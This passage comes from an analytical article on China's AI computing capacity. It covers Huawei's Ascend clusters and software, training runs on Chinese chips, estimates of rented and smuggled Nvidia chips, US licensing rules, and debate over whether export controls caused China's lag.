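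The network is also the best part of the design. It is non-blocking, meaning that all 384 chips can send data at their full 0.4 terabytes a second at the same time, whichever chips they are sending it to. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C "supernodes". If each has the full 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000, more than half the number of 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025.

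### The 8,192-chip Atlas 950

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Huawei's system for the Ascend 950DT, can hold more than 21 times as many chips as CloudMatrix. At full size it has 128 cabinets of chips and 32 of communication equipment, and occupies about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Huawei advertises 8 exaFLOPS (8,000 petaFLOPS) at eight-bit precision, but its product specifications list 58.8 petaFLOPS for each cabinet of 64 chips, or about 7.5 exaFLOPS for all 128 cabinets.

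A non-blocking network for 8,192 chips would need an enormous number of switches and cables, and Epoch AI says Huawei can't build one. Huawei instead connects the chips in levels: 64 in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into this network, slightly more than the 0.9 terabytes a second in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. But chips in different pods share the links at the top level. If the 4,096 chips in one half of the system all sent data to the other half at full speed, those links would have to carry about 4,100 terabytes a second. Huawei hasn't published how much they can carry.

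The system's real speed depends on how well the software confines heavy traffic to neighbouring chips. Models with many experts suit it because spreading the experts widely leaves each weak chip with less to store and compute. The messages between experts are also small, so low-bandwidth links matter less. Splitting single layers across distant pods would work badly.

Huawei planned to ship the SuperPoD in the last quarter of 2026, but the Ascend 950 systems it has described so far are smaller. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that a cloud service built on 1,024-chip clusters would open in China on 30 September. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, opened a cluster in Shanghai that month with room for up to 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend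 950DT* (2026). Another opened in Shantou, on the southern coast, in November. It cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million). Even if all of that went on chips, it would buy fewer than 5,000 at $32,000 each. The cloud and Shanghai clusters are each the size of one pod, so they don't test the links between pods, where congestion is most likely.

Huawei also cut the number of chips in its next system, from the 15,488 it promised for the Atlas 960 in 2025 to 4,096 in the Atlas 960E, which it launched in September 2026, but each will be about twice as fast as a 950. Huawei (2026) says that optical parts mounted close to the processors replace 48,000 plug-in modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs between faults. The power saving is about 134 watts per chip. The gain in reliability may matter more, because if each plug-in module lasted a million hours on average, one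 of the 48,000 would fail about every 21 hours.

### Why clustering doesn't cure the shortage

Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's Rubin rack and 6.7 times as much computing power. He counted each of the two dies in a Rubin package as a processor. Huawei counts its own chips by package, and by that measure the Atlas has 114 times as many. Seven Rubin racks, with about 500 chips in total, could match the Atlas's computing power, although the links between those racks would be slower than the links inside them.

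Connecting chips doesn't increase the number that Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, including those with smuggled memory, which would fill 39 full-size SuperPoDs. By Xu's ratio, those SuperPoDs would match about 260 Rubin racks, or about 19,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips of all types that year.

A large cluster lets one developer train a bigger model than it otherwise could, but other developers then have to wait for chips. The 160,000 chips that DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia are half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's order might take more than a year to fill, because parts were scarce and Huawei also had to supply other customers.

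### Power costs and cheap electricity

China has plenty of electricity, as Patel and colleagues stress, so it can more easily tolerate the CloudMatrix's lower efficiency. Nvidia's racks would need about 240 kilowatts to do arithmetic as fast as one CloudMatrix, which uses about 320 kilowatts more. If electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference adds about $170,000 a year. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a 950DT, the system's 384 chips would cost $7.7 million, so the extra electricity costs about 2 percent of that each year.

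Cheap electricity would cancel the whole difference only if a Chinese data centre paid no more than 43 percent of its American competitor's price, or about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour if the American company paid 8. Chinese prices probably offset only part of the difference, but electricity is such a small share of the total cost that this hardly affects whether a cluster is worth building.

Power can be harder to get than the money to pay for it, and China's advantage is more useful here. Huawei specifies a 100-kilowatt power supply for a cabinet of 64 chips, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would need up to 250 megawatts, a quarter of a one-gigawatt site's capacity. 快科技 describes the Inner Mongolia site as gigawatt-scale and says that these chips are only part of its planned capacity. Using a gigawatt would take about 640,000 of them, twice Epoch AI's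 estimate for 2026. DeepSeek is therefore likely to run short of chips long before power.

The difference in efficiency is growing, though. A cabinet of 950DTs does about 0.6 petaFLOPS per kilowatt at eight-bit precision if it uses its whole power supply. Nvidia's GB200 rack does about 2.5, four times as much. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Plentiful power would be a bigger advantage if Huawei could make ten times as many chips.

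### State computing centres

Chinese officials call data centres for AI "intelligent computing" centres. Local governments, state telecom operators and cloud companies have built them across the country, often together. In a typical arrangement, a local company, Guangdong Tianyima, runs the Shantou cluster with Huawei's equipment at a station where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. The cluster processes requests from customers abroad and sends back the answers. Since 2022 a national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing has steered many new centres towards regions with cheap power, including Inner Mongolia.

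China had 2,592 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in Chinese statistics, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's rough estimate of 2.8 million. The official figure covers both private and state centres and includes imported chips. By Epoch AI's figures, it is about 7 percent of the computing power that foreign firms will produce in 2026 alone. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

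The official total counts all installed chips, including unused ones. In 2025 Chinese and foreign journalists described many of the new centres as partly idle. Some local governments had ordered hardware before they had customers, and others had bought small batches of several brands, which are hard to combine for one large job. Centres can sit idle during a chip shortage because developers need thousands of matching chips on a fast network, and a few hundred mixed chips in a remote province are of little use to them.

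Officials want to join the centres into a national network so that customers can rent spare capacity wherever it is. This would help with small jobs, but it can't turn distant centres into one large training cluster. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and in that time a single 950DT can do 10 trillion eight-bit operations. Chips sharing a layer across that distance would spend almost all their time waiting for data from each other.

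The problem of mixed hardware is easier to fix, at least in part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed FlagOS, open-source software that lets developers write a program once and run it on many kinds of chip. Chi and Xu report that it supports 35 chips from 21 companies and that engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. FlagOS saves engineers work, but the chips still differ in speed, so the fast ones in a mixed cluster often have to wait for the slow ones.

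### CUDA and CANN

Developers rarely write instructions for an AI chip directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which uses short programs called kernels to carry out each operation on the chip. Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, its collection of programming tools and tuned kernels. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore.

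A standard model can run on an Ascend without much rewriting, because Huawei supplies kernels for common operations. But leading developers keep inventing new operations and write their own kernels for them. Code written for CUDA doesn't run on CANN, so engineers have to rewrite it and then find out why it is slow or gives slightly different results. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware, so poor software can slow a developer down more than a slow chip does.

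Nvidia also gets help from AI companies, which push its chips to their limits and report what goes wrong so that it can fix the software or change the next chip. Huawei has had less of this help because the best developers preferred Nvidia. Export controls are now sending more of those developers to Huawei, and Chinese companies that publish their models have little reason to hide the designs from it.

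By December 2026, Huawei had written a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, so that new models could run on Ascend chips with few changes. On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, DeepInfer typically began its answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced 138 tokens a second for one user.

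At off-peak prices, one Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, which analysts told the Global Times was enough to support a commercial service. If the card was a 950DT costing $32,000, it would earn back its price in about 76 days of constant use, not counting the cost of the building, network, electricity and staff. These figures are good evidence that CANN can run a finished model well once DeepSeek's own engineers have worked on it. They are much weaker evidence of how it handles training, or how it would perform for developers with less skilled engineers. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

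### Models trained on Chinese chips

Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. A fault in one chip can stop the rest, and small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving. The table lists the main known attempts.

| Developer | Model | Date | Chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R2 | 2025 | Ascends, number unknown | No completed run |
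| Zhipu | GLM-Image | January 2026 | Ascends, number unknown | Full training of an image generator |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 50,000 Chinese chips | Full training |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | Confirmed by December 2026 | Chinese chips, number unknown | Initial training |
| China Telecom | Xing4.1-Preview | December 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Full training |

The best-known evidence against Huawei's chips is DeepSeek's failure to train a model on them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But the attempt is now old, and later runs on Chinese chips have succeeded.

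Zhipu's GLM-Image is a limited test of Huawei's chips. It generates pictures and has about 16 billion weights, far fewer than a leading language model, so Zhipu could train it on a modest cluster. But Zhipu did show that Huawei's chips and MindSpore could handle every stage of training, which was useful evidence a few months after the news about R2.

China Telecom's training run is the best documented. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. In late November the company broadcast the cluster's status live for three days. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model to suit the Ascend, which is strong at the large multiplications that make up most of a model but weaker at operations on long lists of numbers. Chi and Xu report that this and changes to the training software sped up training by 15 to 30 percent. The cluster had as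 many chips as 21 CloudMatrix systems, so the engineers also had to make training work over the slower network between systems.

The amount of arithmetic was probably modest, however. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. If China Telecom used 20 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model, the total was

$$6 \times 17 \text{ billion} \times 20 \text{ trillion} \approx 2 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

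The 8,192 chips have a combined peak of about 6.4 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. At 30 percent of that speed, they would finish training in about 12 days. A model that needed 50 times as much arithmetic would take the same cluster 20 months to train, which is too long to be practical.

Meituan's run may therefore be the most important of the five. Meituan, mainly a food-delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 from start to finish on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were as fast as 910Cs and reached the same 30 percent of their peak, they could do the 20-month job in about 100 days. Keeping so many chips working together is an achievement, and it makes the R2 failure look more like a problem of early software than a permanent limit of Chinese hardware. But Chi and Xu don't name the maker of the chips, and the cluster's size doesn't show how efficiently Meituan used it.

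ByteDance's case is the least informative. The company confirmed that it did the initial training of its open-source Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, as preparation for larger runs. This doesn't mean that it trains its best commercial models that way.

Most of these reports come from the developers through a state newspaper, and China Telecom is state-owned, so it has political reasons to use Huawei's chips. Outsiders can test how good the models are, but it is harder to learn how many training runs failed first or how much longer the work took than it would have on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI reports that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek, which has more experience with both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips than almost anyone, does not plan to train models on its 950DTs.

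### What developers say they lack

On 6 December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. By then, MiniMax had adapted its work to several kinds of chip, including Huawei's 950DT and one from Alibaba's T-Head, so better software for Chinese chips had not removed the shortage.

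MiniMax also names HBM capacity as a primary limit, since long conversations fill the memory with intermediate results. The company redesigned M4 to need a quarter as much space for each token and moved most of the stored results to solid-state drives, which are far cheaper and slower. The software predicts which results the model will need next and loads them while the chip is working on the previous layer, so the slow drives don't delay it.

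MiniMax reports that at 100 tokens a second for each user, M4 on a 950DT handles three times as much work as Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Nvidia's much faster GB300. But the models differ as well as the chips, so most of the advantage probably comes from M4's design. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300 too. Clever design lets a Chinese company do more with each chip, but American companies can copy the methods MiniMax publishes and apply them to many more chips.

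More efficient models don't necessarily reduce the need for chips. MiniMax uses 30 to 40 percent of its research computing for evaluation and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the results. If each attempt takes less computing, the company can run more of them.

DeepSeek says a lack of high-end computing power also limits how many requests its paid Pro service can handle, and it expects to cut the price sharply once Huawei's 950 systems arrive in large numbers, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Chinese developers have also used American chips in data centres abroad to get around the shortage, but the United States extended its restrictions to this practice in November, according to 정 (2026) in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*.

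## Buying, renting and smuggling foreign chips

Chinese designers have supplied about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies use. The rest comes from foreign chips, which the companies have bought legally, rented in data centres abroad or smuggled into China. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates up to about the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence ranges.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
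|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

The Chinese total includes Huawei chips that use the dies TSMC made for Sophgo. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents. Nine other Chinese designers sold almost 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these average only 17 percent of an H100's speed. They add 29 percent to Huawei's computing power, so the 50 percent that IFP assumed looks too high.

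### Two estimates of the total

The four sources add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk worked out legal and domestic sales mainly from company reports and Epoch AI's data. For rented and smuggled chips, it set a plausible range for each unknown quantity, picked random values from those ranges many thousands of times, and used the median result.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video recommendations, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, so this work needs about 431,000. For training, he took the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half for underreporting, and scaled up to cover other developers. That came to another 128,000.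 He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment:

$$\frac{431{,}000 + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

The 20 percent figure is little more than a guess. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million, so the match with the other estimate is weak confirmation. It is also hard to see why DeepSeek and MiniMax would be short of computing power if four-fifths of the country's chips were idle, unless most of the idle chips are in places like the half-empty state centres.

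An official figure gives ChinaTalk's estimate better support. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech in which China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips.

### American limits on chip sales

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, when a US rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule to cover both chips. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20, which it sold in China until April 2025.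 The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of Nvidia's sales.

| Chip | Legal in China | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only arithmetic understates the H20's usefulness. It reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35, so by memory bandwidth the 1.5 million H20s equal almost 1.8 million H100s. Chinese companies could run models very well on them, but could not train large models efficiently.

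### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials, who had previously refused licences for such chips by default, would now decide case by case.

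The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 on the measure the American government uses for export rules and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. The B300 exceeds both limits.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licences apply only to exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to go to America first, where an independent laboratory tests a sample and the government charges a 25 percent tariff. The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States.

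Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing then restricted imports of the chips. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Some chips arrived in August under case-by-case import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

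*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. American officials still refuse H200s for Chinese companies' sites abroad by default, but they treat Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong may therefore be one of the few locations for the chips that satisfy both the American and Chinese governments.

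On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. In early December the American licensing policy was still in place, but Nvidia was not shipping, and most of the chips already sent had not reached the mainland.

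The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or Reuters' two sources overstated the number.

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Because deliveries of licensed H200s were slow, almost none of those chips can have been licensed H200s. Unless IDC included smuggled chips, most were probably weaker models, with a combined computing power closer to that of 100,000 H100s than 678,000. By then, Huawei had come close to Nvidia in the number of chips shipped and had probably overtaken it in new computing power.

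### Why Beijing refuses chips that its companies want

AsiaOne attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. Washington allowed sales of the A800 and H800 to China for one year, and of the H20 for about a year and a half. A Chinese developer that built its systems around the H200 could lose its supply just as quickly.

Chinese officials also want to protect Huawei and its domestic competitors. The H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei might not lose many sales if China let them in, as long as it can sell every chip it makes. The greater risk is to Huawei's software, because developers who can get Nvidia's chips have less reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's.

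The American licence conditions may be another deterrent. Applicants must describe the buyer's security procedures and list any remote users based in China, so an American agency would learn a good deal about who uses the chips.

Refusing the chips slows Chinese AI developers, who are short of computing power now. Admitting about 10,000 per company looks like a compromise, because that is enough for a serious training run but too few to replace Chinese chips for everyday use.

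### Renting chips abroad

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied. But an American or Malaysian company could own the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. The rules barely covered this because nobody exported a chip to the customer.

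Renting is the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimates, at about 1 million H100-equivalents, and the least certain. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies also rent in America and Europe. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, pay Amazon for some of their cloud computing. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

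Rented chips are often better than anything a Chinese company could legally buy, because data centres in Southeast Asia could get Nvidia's newest chips. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for large-scale training, but its reason, that signals take time to travel to and from China, is weak. During training, the chips exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

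On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted renting too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose was to bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipments. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power on the American measure. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

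$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

The limit applies to a data centre's total for all customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and operators must count linked data centres as one. Based on the earlier estimate of its size, a model like China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview would take more than three months to train on 760 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed. The limit therefore lets these customers run models and small experiments, but not compete with the leading developers.

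Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Much of the rented computing power could therefore still be in use in December. Commercial recommendation systems are also exempt, which could matter a great deal to ByteDance because TikTok depends on one.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying American company. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries will be diverted (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chinese companies could lose up to a third of their computing power if the American government enforced the rule fully and granted no licences, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

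### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is even harder to measure because everyone involved has a reason to hide it. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 17,500 to 780,000. Most were probably H100s and H200s, so ChinaTalk counts each as one H100. It estimates that 312,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, with a range from 176,000 to 565,000.

ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 was 240,000, but it rose by 30 percent after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the American server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. A single case changed the estimate that much, so it depends heavily on which cases investigators find.

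The Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in one quarter of 2025. The most popular was the B200, a Blackwell chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 B200s, equivalent to about 60,000 H100s. Four such quarters would bring in the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, which is within ChinaTalk's range. This is only a rough check, because black-market prices are probably higher than $40,000, which would lower the figure, while the $1 billion was a minimum.

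The sevenfold range for the two years together is probably too wide. ChinaTalk added the low ends together and the high ends together, but both years' estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction. Some of the chips may also be hard to use in large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

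Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof that it smuggled chips to China, although Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating the company. $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips at $40,000 each. If even a fifth of them had gone to China, ChinaTalk's estimate would need a large correction.

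The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, treated smuggling and renting as parts of the same problem. In his opening statement, transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, he cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Legal imports and domestic production in 2026

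In 2026 Chinese companies probably got far more new computing power from domestic chips than from legal imports. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to about 100,000 H200s, and the weaker chips it shipped in the first half of the year may have added 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents. If other Chinese designers add 29 percent to that, as in ChinaTalk's count, domestic production comes to 1.1 million, more than five times the legal imports.

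Beijing's refusal explains much, but not all, of the difference. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had also reached the mainland, legal imports would have been about 800,000 H100-equivalents, still less than domestic production.

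## How much of the lag export controls explain

Tobin wrote that American export controls had slowed China's chip industry and had also strengthened its drive to make its own chips. Both can be true, because a rule can keep SMIC from getting a machine this year and also give a Chinese toolmaker a customer that helps it build a better machine later. Testing either claim requires estimating what Chinese companies would have done without the controls. People who agree about Chinese output still disagree about whether the controls are good for the United States.

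### China's share before the controls

Chinese designers had a tiny share of AI chip sales before the controls too. Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market, and Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, says it had 90 percent or more. China brought in 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the time, according to McGuire. If Chinese designers had the rest of their home market and sold little abroad, their sales were between 1 and 3 percent of Nvidia's:

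$$0.20 \times \frac{5}{95} \approx 1\% \qquad 0.25 \times \frac{10}{90} \approx 3\%$$

This comparison uses revenue rather than computing power, but it suggests the controls did not reduce a large Chinese share to 2 percent. The controls took away Huawei's best supplier and its strongest competitor at about the same time. Without them, Huawei would probably still order its chips from TSMC and its memory from Samsung. Its chips would be much faster, but they would have to compete with Nvidia's in China, and hardly any would be made in Chinese factories. The controls have therefore made Chinese-designed chips worse while probably increasing the number made in China.

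The effect of export controls on Chinese AI developers is clearer, since those companies would have bought far more Nvidia chips without them. How much they lost depends on how many restricted chips reached China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell rack, that is about 750,000 chips, well above ChinaTalk's middle estimate for smuggling.

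### The case that controls caused the lag

McGuire argues that SMIC can't get beyond 7 nm because it can't buy EUV lithography machines, which limits Huawei to the chips SMIC can make. Nvidia last used a 7 nm process in 2020, for the A100. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that Chinese companies need ASML's immersion machines for every AI chip and every unit of HBM they make. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, also attributes much of China's growing lag to the controls.

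McGuire also points out that the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C, which he takes as a sign that Huawei has hit a ceiling. That is weaker evidence, because Huawei probably chose the 950's smaller dies to improve yield and plans to double the speed with its next chip.

SMIC's record against TSMC gives a rough idea of how much the controls have cost it. The table shows when each company began production.

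| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | By 2023 | About 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not yet at full 5 nm density | More than 6 years |

SMIC developed its 14 nm process before the main controls and was still four years late. If it had stayed four or five years behind, it would have started making 5 nm chips in 2024 or 2025. By this measure, the controls have delayed SMIC by about two years so far, and the delay will keep growing until SMIC reaches 5 nm. Even this estimate may be too high, because EUV machines don't guarantee success. Samsung and Intel can buy them, yet TSMC has almost 90 percent of leading-edge capacity.

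The rule on HBM is easier to assess because it blocks a part that Huawei is short of. By the earlier estimate, SMIC could supply enough dies for 3.5 million 910Cs in 2026. With enough foreign HBM, those chips would match about 2.8 million H100s, or nearly 8 percent of foreign output instead of Huawei's 2.4 percent. Huawei would need around 40 million memory stacks to make them, 28 million for the chips themselves and the rest to allow for packages that fail. That is about a sixth of the HBM that TrendForce expected the world to ship that year, and Huawei would have to outbid Nvidia for it. If SMIC makes only a third as many advanced wafers, as Nikkei Asia's figure implies, foreign HBM would add almost no computing power. The HBM rule may therefore have cut Huawei's computing power in 2026 by anywhere from very little to two-thirds.

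Huang doubts that slower chips hold China back much. In April 2026 he asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why Chinese companies couldn't "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free", and said that China made 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that those chips run cars and washing machines, and calculates that it would take more than two billion of them to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

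Huang's argument is stronger for AI chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix shows, but Huawei can't make enough chips. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 100 times as many by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

Supporters of the controls have overestimated them before. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article comparing the controls with Cold War trade controls, collects early descriptions of Huawei as "crippled", "kneecapped" and "decimated". Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), who want tighter rules, wrote in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* that the EUV ban had held but Huawei was still close to making millions of AI chips.

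### The case that controls backfire

Huang's main argument is about customers. He told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia had gone from 95 percent of the Chinese market to zero. He also said about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology. The zero figure was exaggerated or at least temporary, because IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent in the first half of 2026. But Chinese designers did gain customers, reaching 41 percent of the market in 2025, according to IDC figures that Chan cites, and more than half by mid-2026.

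Those customers don't give Huawei more wafers or memory, so they have done little to raise its output in 2026. They probably help its software more. DeepSeek would have had less reason to write DeepInfer for Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* also argues that banning chip sales speeds up Chinese development. As evidence, it says Huawei moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China after losing access to TSMC and was making the 910B there by 2022. This is a poor example, because Huawei got more than 2 million dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC through Sophgo. ITIF agrees with McGuire about chipmaking tools, though, and wants to keep the controls on them because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

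Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks the tool controls backfired as well. He argues in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) that Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools if the October 2022 rules had not stopped them from buying the best foreign ones. Toolmakers need factories as customers because many faults show up only when a machine is used in production. An industry insider told Triolo that the switch to domestic tools was the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

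Equipment purchases support Triolo's view. Domestic suppliers' share of Chinese factories' equipment spending rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers when they add capacity.

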